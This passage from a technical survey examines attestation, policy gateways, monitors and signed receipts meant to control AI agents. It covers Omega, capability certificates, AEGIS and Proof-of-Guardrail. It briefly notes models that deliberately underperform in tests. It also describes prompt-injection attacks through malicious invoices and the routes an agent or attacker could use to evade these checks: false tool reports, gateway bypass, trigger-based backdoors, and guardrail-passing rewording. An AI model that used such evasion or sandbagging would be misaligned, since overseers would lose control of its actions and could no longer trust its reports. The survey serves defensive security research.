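Outside tools are missing from this list. Bodea and colleagues say that Omega must measure a tool before an agent relies on it, and their analysis of how Omega stops malicious tools depends on this. But their description of the protocol has no step in which an outside service, such as the bank, provides a measurement.

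The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving that protocols are secure against an attacker who controls the network. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega machine produced the result with the requested components, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof covers any number of users and machines running at once. It assumes that the hardware's reports are correct and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry.

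Unlike Cerisier's proof, this one covers remote attestation. However, it is about the messages that users and machines exchange, whereas Cerisier's is about the instructions a processor executes. This proof would therefore still hold if a bug made the orchestrator approve payments to C.

### What Omega assumes after the check

Omega treats models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has validated them. After that, it assumes each component behaves according to its measurement, and it doesn't try to defend against a later compromise.

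This assumption does little harm for the language model, because the policy engine still checks every tool call even if a malicious invoice takes over a model with the right hash. The assumption is riskier for outside tools. If an attacker breaks into a payment tool after the company validates it, Omega will keep sending it orders without checking what the tool does with them.

Omega's design assumes that the platform and the orchestrator can be trusted. In the prototype, these include Linux and a Python program, which is a lot of code to rely on for complete mediation. An attacker who found a bug in how the orchestrator reads messages might bypass the policy without changing the measurements. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels, so a cloud provider that opened the server could defeat the design.

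### What the tests of Omega measured

The prototype doesn't yet use the processor's privilege levels to isolate agents, and Bodea and colleagues tested it without the measured start-up. Their tests are therefore useful for judging speed and policies, but they don't show whether an agent could break out and reach the network. The researchers measured how long switching between privilege levels takes, and they estimate that full isolation would add at most 0.03 percent to a task's running time.

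Without the measured start-up, an Omega agent started in about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than a separate protected virtual machine. The researchers also ran web tasks from the WebArena benchmark with a small Llama model. Each turn took 5 to 20 percent less time than with separate protected machines, but on average 36 percent more than in ordinary containers, which offer no protection from the cloud provider. These figures exclude the time Omega takes to calculate measurements.

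For the attack tests, the researchers adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They used the open model GPT OSS 120B with simulated tools, and ran 20 prompts per attack type, ten times each.

| Attack | Example | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | Emailing a file of secret keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
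| Repeating an action | Buying two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Using a forbidden resource | Reading a file that the agent's instructions rule out | 100% | 0% |
| Gaining privileges | Displaying the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing an action | Adding 1,000 dollars to a transfer | 100% | 0%, with user confirmation |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and gave each type of attack a policy designed to stop it. The results show that the engine blocks the calls a policy forbids. A real company would have to think of the right policy before the attack. For the attack in the last row, it would also need someone to notice that a transfer of $125 had become $1,125.

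Blocking an attack didn't always let the agent complete the user's task. With GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts without an attack, 71.2 percent with a malicious instruction, and 81 percent when a policy blocked the attack. A small DeepSeek model fell from 76 to 18.3 percent and recovered only to 27.3 percent. Someone who sends the company malicious invoices could therefore still stop many payments, even if they couldn't redirect them. The policy check took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to answer.

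### Certificates that list an agent's tools

An agent can gain new abilities without any change to its program, for example by finding a new tool on the internet. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint from the company Genupixel Technology, proposes to detect this with a "capability-bound certificate" that contains a hash of the agent's approved tools. "Capability" here means the model and tools available to an agent, not an unforgeable reference.

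For each tool, the list contains an identifier, a version, a hash h and a set of permissions P. The certificate's issuer puts the list in a standard order and calculates

H = SHA-256((id1, version1, h1, P1), (id2, version2, h2, P2), ...).

Suppose the payment agent's certificate covers the bank's transfer tool and an email account. If somebody adds a web browser, the hash of the tool list no longer matches H. The verifier then denies the agent all credentials until the company approves the new list and issues another certificate. Reading a new invoice doesn't change the hash, since the list contains tools but no data.

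The certificate also names the model and limits delegation. The payment agent can't give a helper a higher trust level than its own or let it use a model outside the approved set, and each handover must reduce the number of further handovers allowed.

The check depends on who reports the current list of tools. In one version Zhou describes, the agent recalculates the hash itself. An attacker who controls the agent could submit the hash of the approved list while using a browser that isn't on it. Zhou's security proof rules out forged certificates and two lists with the same hash, but not a false report.

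A proxy that carries the agent's tool calls could check each one against the approved list, and Zhou built a demonstration of such a proxy. But it can check only the calls that pass through it, so something else has to block the agent's direct access to the network, as Omega's platform is designed to do.

### A closed tool with the same description

If a tool's source code is public, h is a hash of that code. For a closed-source tool, h is a hash of only the public description, which contains the tool's name, version, and input and output formats.

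The provider can therefore change what a closed tool does without changing the hash. For example, a new version of the transfer tool, which takes an account number and an amount, might also send the suppliers' bank details to a data broker or add a small payment to somebody else's account. If the provider left the description and version number alone, the agent's certificate would still be valid and the agent would keep using the tool.

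Publishing the source code doesn't fully solve this if the tool runs on the provider's server, because the provider could run different code. The company would also need an attestation from that server.

If the certificate lists a general-purpose tool, such as one that runs any program, the hash shows that the company approved the tool but not what the agent will do with it. The agent could use it to do the work of many other tools that the company never approved. Zhou suggests restricting such tools to a sandbox or monitoring them while they run.

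### Running the model again

Zhou adds a check on the model itself. The verifier reruns the declared model on a recorded input with the same settings and compares the new answer with the recorded one. The main measure is the share of character positions where the two answers match.

Suppose someone has secretly replaced the model, and the replacement gives a clearly different answer for a share p of inputs. It passes n independent random checks with probability (1 − p)^n. If it passes all n, the verifier can conclude with 99 percent confidence that

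p ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

After 100 successful checks, p is at most about 4.5 percent, and after 200 about 2.3 percent. A replacement that misbehaves on one invoice in fifty could still pass. An attacker might also train the model to change the account number only when an invoice contains a certain phrase, which random checks would rarely include.

The method also needs a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at the setting that minimizes randomness. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the same prompt agreed in 98.7 percent of characters, Kimi K2.5's in only 16.9 percent, and answers from different models in 11.4 percent. The description of this experiment seems to contain a mistake, since it gives a total of 5,400 calls, but 100 prompts repeated ten times on nine models would need 9,000.

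The best threshold for telling the models apart was 14.6 percent agreement, which is much too low to protect a payment. "Pay 400 euros to A" and "pay 400 euros to C" agree in 17 of 18 characters, or 94 percent, so they would pass even the 85 percent threshold that Zhou used in a later test. Requiring identical answers would catch the changed letter but also reject honest answers from most of these models.

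The check is better at detecting a replaced model. Zhou retrained three small open models to have hidden behaviours, and the check detected the replacements at least 90 percent of the time in every configuration. They were easy to detect because retraining had also changed the models' ordinary answers. Zhou expects that more careful methods could make replacements harder to detect.

Rerunning the model doesn't help against prompt injection, because the model would read the same malicious invoice and probably propose the same payment. Zhou also expects the check to expose changes in closed tools, but this seems doubtful. If the verifier reuses the tool's recorded answer, the model responds as it did before. If the verifier calls the tool again, it gets the new version's answer but may pay the supplier twice.

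In an end-to-end test with five agents and real calls to Claude, the full system detected all seven attacks, including an unapproved tool, a different model and an altered log. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs and added about 10 milliseconds to a task of about 60 seconds. But the attacks closely match the system's checks. For example, the unapproved tool was not on the list, and nobody tried to hide it by reporting the old list.

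### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, consider agents that belong to different organizations. Their design puts the checks in a reference monitor, a single checkpoint outside the language model that every request must pass. The monitor does five things:

- It checks that the sender signed the request with its private key.
- It checks the certificate that the sender's organization issued for that key.
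- It checks that the agent about to answer has its approved model, search tool and system prompt.
- It checks each database read or write against three rules. One of them stops an outside organization from changing records.
- It records each allowed read or write in a signed log.

Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulation of eight organizations with offices such as admissions and financial aid, but the attack tests used only two of them. They tried 14 attacks on five models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. A panel of five language models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also among the models tested.

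The share of attacks stopped rose from 43 percent without the monitor to 84 percent with all its blocking checks enabled. For three attacks, the researchers inferred some of the results from how the checks work instead of measuring them. For the other eleven, the share rose from 40 to 80 percent. Agents completed about as many honest tasks with the monitor as without it, and the checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond per request.

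| Attack | Stopped before adding the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing the search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Changing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Ordering another organization to change its records | 16% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | No check targets it | 52% with all checks |

The first three results come from the configuration check. Some attacks failed before the researchers added this check because the models refused. A replaced model would usually not refuse, so only the comparison with the approved model stopped the replacement attack.

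### Why a comparison in one process is weaker evidence

In the simulation, the agents and the monitor run in the same process. The monitor reads the agent's current settings from ordinary memory and compares them with stored values. Nguyen and Husain argue that a signature would add nothing, because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. That is true of the simulation but not of the bank and the company's rented server, which are separate parties.

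If the payment agent ran in an ordinary process, a technician at the cloud provider could change its system prompt and then either replace the stored hash or edit the monitor so that every comparison succeeded. The bank would see only a message that the check had passed.

A TEE would keep the technician out of the agent's memory, and a signed hardware report would let the bank check whether someone had started a modified monitor. The simulation's result, by contrast, is evidence only to someone who already trusts the computer that produced it.

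The check on the search tool has another weakness. It compares the names of the tool's module and function, so it would apparently miss a change to the function's code if the names stayed the same. A hash of the source code, as in Zhou's certificates, would detect that change.

Nguyen and Husain also released a software package in which each request carries a signed report of the sender's model, tools and prompt. The receiving organization compares the report with the approved values in the sender's identity token. This is closer to remote attestation, but the sender's own server produces the report, so anyone who controls that server can sign a false one. The published results come from the simulation, not this package. The simulation checks only the first agent a request reaches, so an altered agent further along the chain would go undetected.

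### Effects that escape the check

The three designs put the check in different places, and this affects how much an attacker can get around.

| | Omega | Capability-bound certificates | Agent Trust Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In the orchestrator, outside the agent's memory but on the same protected machine | At the verifier that grants access to credentials, and in a proxy for tool calls | In the agent's own process in the simulation, or in a proxy in front of the agent in the released package |
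| What the company must trust | AMD's and Nvidia's hardware, the monitor, the platform, the orchestrator and the registry | The certificate issuers, the verifier and whatever reports the agent's current tools | Each organization's certificate authority, the monitor and the server it runs on |
| Which effects escape | What an outside tool does after an allowed call | The same, as well as calls that avoid the proxy | The same, as well as actions that don't use the checked database functions |

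Of the three, only Omega is designed to close off the agent's network access, which gives it a strong defense against an agent that tries to contact the bank directly. AgentCap, whose tokens each cover a single tool call, also needs something to stop the agent from bypassing its gateway to reach tools.

Omega doesn't make the bank refuse orders sent from outside its platform. To get the bank to refuse them, the company still has to replace any old payment credential and have a key broker release the new one only to Omega's platform, or the bank has to require an attestation with each order. Either way, the credential should stay with the platform, where the agent can't read it.

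Email to the finance clerk is harder to control. The company's policy could block messages that contain C's account number, but the agent could write the number in words or split it across two messages. It would be safer to send the clerk's payments through the same gateway, or to require the clerk to check every request against a purchase order.

An allowed call can have effects long after it is made. Suppose the agent has no access to the transfer function and may only mark invoices as "approved" in the accounting system. If that system pays all approved invoices every night, the agent can still cause a payment by approving an invoice. Omega would log the approval as an ordinary database update, and Zhou's certificate would still be valid because the agent used only its approved tools.

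To rely on premise 4, the company therefore has to find out what each tool can cause, including actions by people and other software. For money, it can put the final check at the bank, because every payment from its account goes through there. But outgoing information doesn't all pass through one place where the company could check it. For example, a search query can carry a confidential figure to an outside company, and the platform can't get the figure back once it has allowed the query.

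## Attesting properties and behaviour instead of code

Even if every payment and email passes a check, the checks only enforce the permission the company wrote. Premise 5 requires that this permission exclude the harm, and a measurement helps little with that.

Part of the difficulty is that a program's actions depend on its input. The measurement 85 identifies release 4 of the payment agent, but the company cares about what the agent will do with the next invoice. The hash is 85 both when the agent pays an honest invoice from B and when it pays a forged one in A's name. Someone could read an ordinary program's code to find out how it treats each kind of invoice, but nobody can reliably do that with the billions of numbers in a language model.

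The other difficulty is that harmless operations can add up to a harmful one.

### A customer file and an email

Suppose the company has another agent, which answers customers' questions. It is allowed to read the customer file and send email. The company wants to keep customers' details from reaching strangers.

| What the agent does, in order | Can it leak the details? |
|---|---|
| Reads the file | No |
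| Sends an email | No |
| Sends an email, then reads the file | No |
| Reads the file, then sends an email | Yes |

A gateway that evaluates each operation separately has good reason to allow both. The last two rows contain the same operations, so the gateway has to record what the agent did earlier and in what order. Checking every sequence in advance isn't realistic, because an agent with 20 operations can combine them in 20^10 ways in ten steps, or about ten trillion.

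The leak can also span several runs. The agent might read the file on Monday and save a note, which a fresh copy loads on Tuesday before sending the email. Or one agent might read the file and put the details in a shared folder, where another agent that is allowed to send email finds them. A stranger could cause any of this by turning the agent into a confused deputy, but it could also happen by accident, if the agent pastes the wrong customer's details into a reply.

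### Semantic remote attestation

The idea of attesting to behaviour is older than AI agents. In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz pointed out that a signed hash shows only which program is running, so any assurance about what the program will do still comes from trusting its vendor.

They proposed that a trusted virtual machine attest to a program's behaviour instead of its code. Here, a virtual machine is the software layer that runs portable programs, such as those written in Java, rather than a rented virtual server. It can analyse a program's code before the run and monitor its messages during it. The remote party sends a small program that performs the check it wants, and the virtual machine runs it and signs the result.

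One prototype used a modified version of Java to monitor a file-sharing program. Participants in such networks could flood a victim with traffic by falsely announcing that the victim's computer had a popular file. The modified Java checked that each computer announced only its own address and offered only files it actually had. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without these checks. The other prototype tested the speed and numerical accuracy of volunteers' computers before giving them parts of a search for large prime numbers.

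With this approach, the bank could ask for the property "every order names A or B" instead of the measurement 85. Release 5 would then pass without anyone updating a list. But the bank would still have to recognize the trusted layer and its libraries by their hashes, because a modified layer could sign anything. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so in their prototypes the chain of signatures started with the operating system. Their watcher also checked one message at a time, so it wouldn't have caught the agent that reads a file and then sends an email. As future work, they suggested information-flow analysis, which could show whether a program leaks confidential data.

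### Signed test results for models

Deriving a language model's properties from its weights is much harder than deriving an ordinary program's properties from its code. Researchers therefore test the model and attest to the test, an approach they call property attestation.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, run a measuring program inside a TEE. For an accuracy test, the TEE signs

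(h(M), h(D), accuracy),

where h(M) and h(D) are the hashes of the model and the test data. Other attestations cover the make-up of a training set, the training of a model on that set, and the production of one answer from one input. Because h(M) appears in several of them, a customer can link a particular answer to a model with a known accuracy and known training data. Somebody else has to vouch for the test data, since the model's owner could choose easy questions.

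The customer also has to know which measuring program produced the result. A program that reported "accuracy 99 percent" without testing anything could also get a genuine hardware signature. Laminator's verifier therefore has a list of approved measuring programs, identified by hash, and the claims each may produce.

Duddu and colleagues used census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, with models of about 12,000 to 15 million parameters. They expected attestation to add little overhead compared with the work being attested, except when attesting a single answer. Their smaller model for predicting income was right 78 percent of the time. Attestation lets a customer trust that figure, but the customer still has to decide whether the model is accurate enough.

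Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, deal with a developer who won't reveal the model and an auditor who won't reveal the test, for fear that the developer will train on it. Their protocol works as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a public software image and generates a key pair. Its report ties the public key to that image.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
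3. The TEE runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. It publishes this record in a public log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE checks that the loaded model has the hash from the audit. It then signs a statement linking the model, prompt, answer and score.

They tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on AWS Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

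| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times, is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

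Their design also lets a developer audit the compressed model and then offer the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. This record doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and the scores in the table suggest that they can differ noticeably.

### Attesting larger models and datasets

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends property attestation to large generative models, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The signed report covers the operation, hashes of its inputs and outputs, the challenge, the software in the virtual machine and, if the operation uses a GPU, the GPU's own report.

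Training data was a harder problem because it often doesn't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from the provider's disk in random order. Even if the whole disk were hashed beforehand, the provider could change a record before the program reads it. A chain of hashes like the one in a measurement register would give a different value for every order.

PAL\*M instead hashes each record when the program reads it, and multiplies the hashes:

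h(d1 || 1) × h(d2 || 2) × ... × h(dn || n) mod q,

where d1 to dn are the records and q is a very large prime number. If three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. If someone replaces the last record with one whose hash is 8, it becomes 120. Each hash also includes the record's position, so the provider can't swap two records unnoticed. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

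The times below are for the same protected machine with and without PAL\*M. The data was on disk for the first three rows. The increases are calculated from the paper's times.

| Operation | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
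| Chat of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| One answer from Llama 3.1 | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The paper's abstract gives an overhead of less than 11 percent of the total time for common operations, though two of the paper's results slightly exceed that. The overhead in the last row is so high because hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights takes about 27 seconds. An agent that attests a whole day's work at once would spread that time over many invoices.

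Chantasantitam and colleagues used the protocol checker Tamarin to prove that an accepted report matches the operation, its inputs and its output. The proof treats the operation as a single abstract step, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the test program. A developer could also still run a test ten times and publish the best result. For single answers, they suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire, which limits the time for repeated attempts.

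### Watching the agent at work

A test result describes the model before it starts a job. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that checks what an agent does during the job. AEGIS is designed for supercomputers that many research groups share, where an agent has all the file permissions of the researcher who started it, including those for unrelated projects. An instruction hidden in a shared data file could make the agent read another project's data and send it out in its encrypted requests to a language model provider.

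AEGIS works in five steps:

1. It gives each job a signed profile of allowed behaviour, covering files, network addresses, tools, running time and the movement of data. A person can write the profile or choose a template, or a language model can derive it from the job description.
2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records which files the agent opens, how much it reads and writes, where it connects and which programs it starts.
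3. Every second, the monitoring software signs this record and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the record with the profile and grades any violation.
5. Depending on the grade, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The verifier also compares agents across the cluster. It raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, unless the profiles allow them to share data. This could catch the two agents that pass customer details through a shared folder.

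Li and colleagues tested the working system on a single server with 256 processor cores, not a full supercomputer. They ran each of four types of attack three times, and AEGIS detected all of them. Detection took about half a second because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. By then the attacks had sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the type, which is a small amount but enough to include a 32-byte secret key.

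The comparison with other defences comes from a controlled simulation with the same four types of attack.

| Defence | Attack types detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS with all its checks | 4 of 4 |
| AEGIS without its list of known malicious instructions | 3 of 4 |
| AEGIS checking only file paths | 0 of 4 |
| Inspection of outgoing data | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing of file access | 2 of 4 |
| Strict sandbox | 2 of 4 |
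| Analysis of each agent's behaviour separately | 0 of 4 |

AEGIS leaves the list of known malicious instructions off by default, so the result in the second row may be closer to what an ordinary installation would achieve. Four types of attack are also too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

The simulation produced no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. Even if those actions were a random sample, a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent would be consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence. An agent that performs thousands of actions a day could still trigger many false alarms.

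The verifier used about 0.04 percent of processor time. In stress tests, the monitor slowed opening files by 24 percent and reading them by 28 percent, but ordinary programs spend only part of their time on these operations. In the simulation, total overhead rose from 1.1 percent with 10 agents to 4.0 percent with 500.

AEGIS uses the word "attestation" more loosely than hardware makers do. Software on the server signs the record. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, monitor and scheduler are trustworthy, and they describe no hardware root of trust. The record is therefore useful to the supercomputer's operator but wouldn't convince an outsider who distrusts the operator.

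### Where the evidence falls short of premise 5

To rely on a test result, the company has to assume that the agent will behave the same way on new inputs. Suppose the payment agent handles 500 test invoices without a wrong payment, and a TEE signs the result. If later invoices resemble the test invoices, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.6 percent. But an attacker can try many wordings until one works, and the test result is little evidence of how the agent will handle that wording. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately do badly in tests. A model that behaved well only in tests would also get a genuine signature.

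To rely on AEGIS, the company has to assume that the profile fits the job. Customers may write from any address, so the customer agent's profile might allow email to anyone. The agent could then send the customer file to a stranger without violating the profile. Li and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach and say a person should review the profiles where the stakes are high. If a language model derives the profile, someone who can influence the job description may be able to loosen the constraints. A profile that is too narrow blocks legitimate work.

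Even a good profile may not help if the monitor can't capture the relevant information. The kernel's records can show that the agent read a file and then sent 2,000 bytes over an encrypted connection, but not whether those bytes contained customer details.

Finally, the response may come too late. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS doesn't prevent the first step of an attack. Reporting every tenth of a second reduced the delay to about 50 milliseconds, but by then the agent may already have emailed the secret, and stopping the agent wouldn't help. Stopping it is useful if it has copied only the first thousand of a million records.

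### Blocking the harmful combination

The company can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent fewer permissions. To answer a question from customer 17, it could start a new agent that can read only that customer's record and send email only to that customer's address. The agent could still email what it reads, but not to a stranger. This prevents the leak whatever the model does, provided the address on file is correct. It works less well for open-ended jobs that need many records.

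Information-flow rules can cover broader jobs. The company attaches to each piece of data a list of people who may see it, and the program around the model keeps track of what the agent has read. After several reads, the permitted recipients are only those on every list:

recipients = readers(data 1) ∩ readers(data 2) ∩ ...

Suppose the agent reads customer 17's record, which only staff and customer 17 may see. It can then write to staff or to customer 17. If it also reads customer 18's record, it can write only to staff, and the email gateway blocks messages to any customer. The rule has to cover everything the agent writes, because nobody can reliably tell which record influenced which sentence. It also has to apply when the data moves into saved notes, shared folders and other agents, or the two-agent version of the leak would still work.

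The drawback is that the agent gradually loses the ability to write to anyone outside the company, even about harmless matters. Starting a new agent for each customer avoids this. A small program could also release fixed kinds of information, such as a delivery date, after checking the format.

A measurement is useful again here if it covers the program that enforces the rule, because the bank or a customer can then check that the rule applies to every input, not only the inputs covered by a signed test result. This is close to Haldar and colleagues' idea, except that the program blocks the message instead of only reporting on it.

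The company can require a person's approval for irreversible operations, as Omega's policies allow. These include emailing a stranger or making a payment that the bank can't recall, but not deleting a file that has a backup. As with Das's approvals, the gateway must accept only the exact version that the person saw. This works best for a few important operations, because someone who has to approve 200 orders a day will probably stop reading them.

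| Measure | When it acts | What it does about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Signed test result | Before the agent gets its permission | Can keep out a model that fails the test, but doesn't block any particular operation |
| AEGIS | Shortly after an operation | Detects a violation and may prevent further ones |
| Narrower permission | Before the operation | Prevents anything outside the permission |
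| Information-flow rule at the gateway | Before the operation | Prevents forbidden flows if the lists of readers are right |
| The same rule applied to a log | After the operation | Only detects |
| Human approval | Before the operation | Prevents the harm if the person notices it |

The forged 400-euro invoice in A's name would still get past most of these, because it leaks nothing and the agent's behaviour fits its job. A person or the gateway would have to check the invoice against purchase or delivery records to stop it.

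## Showing outsiders what ran and under which limits

Suppose the company's gateway now compares every invoice with the purchase records. In January an auditor asks whether that check was running on 3 March, when 400 euros went to supplier A. The company can show its log, but it wrote the log itself and could have changed it since.

A receipt would be better evidence. It is a signed record, made during or after a run, of what ran and which rules the software applied. It doesn't stop anything, so if it shows on Tuesday that the agent paid account C on Monday, the money has still gone. But it can settle a dispute, and it gives outsiders a reason to believe that a limit they can't inspect was applied.

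How much a receipt helps depends on who wants it. A user wants to know about one answer, and an auditor wants to know about a year of payments. A regulator may want to know about everything the operator ran, including runs that left no receipt.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks a model's input, answers or tool calls and blocks whatever breaks its rules. Someone who chats with another person's agent can't tell whether it has one. The developer could publish the whole agent, but many developers want to keep their prompts secret. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to prove that the guardrail ran while the agent stays private:

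1. The developer puts a public guardrail into a public wrapper program, f, which handles everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. A TEE loads f and measures it.
2. f loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a question x. f runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response r.
4. f gets a signed report from the TEE with f's measurement and the hash H(x, r).
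5. The user calculates the expected measurement from f's public code, checks the signature and computes H(x, r) again.

If everything matches, the user knows that r came from f, and anyone can read f's code to confirm that the guardrail checks each response. The design also allows a report with only H(r), which is riskier because a developer could reuse the proof for the response "Yes, that is safe" with any question.

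Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages for its owner, and ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves. People who chatted with the agent on Telegram could ask it for a proof. To test the system, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time. Any correct use of hashes and signatures should detect these changes, so the trials check the implementation but don't show whether the system would withstand a clever attacker.

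The enclave slowed each task by 25 to 38 percent:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues give an average of 34 percent, which apparently includes the tenth of a second it takes to produce each report. That seems acceptable for a chatbot. The enclave also needs a larger server, because all its software has to fit in memory. The larger server costs 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04, which is 18.5 times as much but still only about 138 dollars a month.

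The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof that they ran. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, missed 46 percent of unsafe messages, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki, which checks statements by searching the web, missed 19 percent of false statements and failed to recognize 39 percent of true ones.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test harmful answers against it until some pass. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice with a valid proof. This may not take much skill, since the agent could try several wordings of the same bad advice and send the first one that passes. The user would see a proof only for that one.

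The private agent is another weak point because it may be able to turn off the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts, not executable code, at that stage.

In the tests, Llama Guard and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside services, so the measurement did not cover either. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

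### Three formats for a receipt

A proof of guardrail establishes one fact about one answer. Three other proposals record more.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft whose March version expired in September, defines a receipt for a single answer from a model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026), a July preprint, combines a signed log of an agent's actions with remote attestation as Birkholz and colleagues describe it. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) covers an agent's tool calls. OPAQUE (2026) leads its development, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as partners. OPAQUE first showed TRACE in June 2026 and announced in August that it had contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation.

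| | AIR | Sokolov's proposal | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record contains | Hashes of the model, request, response and attestation report, with a sequence number | The action, who authorized it, the inputs, the tool calls and the outcome | Hashes of the policy and the tool calls, the number of calls, and details of the model and hardware |
| Who signs | The workload | The agent's software signs the log, and a security chip signs a hash of the outcome | A gateway, with a key that stays in its TEE |
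| What could be missing | The last receipts of a session, or whole sessions | Actions that the agent's software never logged | Calls that avoid the gateway, and whatever a tool does after a call |

AIR doesn't define how the workload's signing key relates to the TEE. Tsyrulnikov warns that the signature alone doesn't show that a TEE was involved. A company could sign receipts on an ordinary laptop and attach a genuine attestation report from another machine. Including the workload's public key in the hardware's attestation report fixes this, as with the payment agent's token.

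Even then, an AIR receipt is only as trustworthy as the program that signs it, which could sign hashes of data that never went through the model. The policy field is only text, such as "policy-2026.02", so it isn't evidence that the program applied any rule. The time comes from the workload's clock, which in a Nitro enclave is the host's clock.

The sequence numbers help an auditor notice some missing receipts. Suppose the payment agent produces 50 receipts in one session. If the company withholds number 20, the auditor sees a gap. If it withholds numbers 41 to 50, the list ends at 40 and the auditor sees no gap. The numbering also restarts whenever the workload does, so a missing session leaves no gap either.

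The hashes may reveal more than the company expects. A payment of up to 500 euros to A or B, in whole cents, has only 2 × 50,000 = 100,000 possible forms. If the rest of the message is predictable, anyone with the receipt can hash all 100,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. Tsyrulnikov gives the same warning about yes-or-no questions.

Sokolov objects that with an ordinary log, "the witness is also the suspect". In his design, the verifier supplies a nonce, and the security chip signs it together with a hash of the action's outcome and the machine's measurements. The auditor then gets two verdicts. The log shows whether the action was authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate. The chip's report shows whether the platform is attested (the measurements match), contested (they differ) or expired (the evidence is out of date). The most revealing combination is "authorized" and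 "contested", where the log looks clean but the machine wasn't running what the operator claimed.

Sokolov tested four cases. The verifier marked a valid report as attested, a changed model measurement as contested, and a replayed report as expired, and it rejected a forged outcome. The tests used a software emulator in place of the chip, a synthetic log, and a made-up hash in place of the model. Sokolov calls the result a feasibility demonstration, not a hardware-rooted guarantee. The log's entries form a chain that exposes later changes, but the chain can't reveal an action that the agent's software never recorded.

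### What a TRACE record covers

OPAQUE's chief executive says of AI models and agents that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". This vendor's claim is broader than what the software now records.

*cMCP* (2026) documents a gateway that produces TRACE records. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway, which runs in a TEE and has already put the hash of its policy into the hardware's report. The gateway checks each call against that policy, then allows it, refuses it or removes part of it, and adds the decision to a hash chain. It signs a record at the end of the session. An operator can also set it to sign one for each call.

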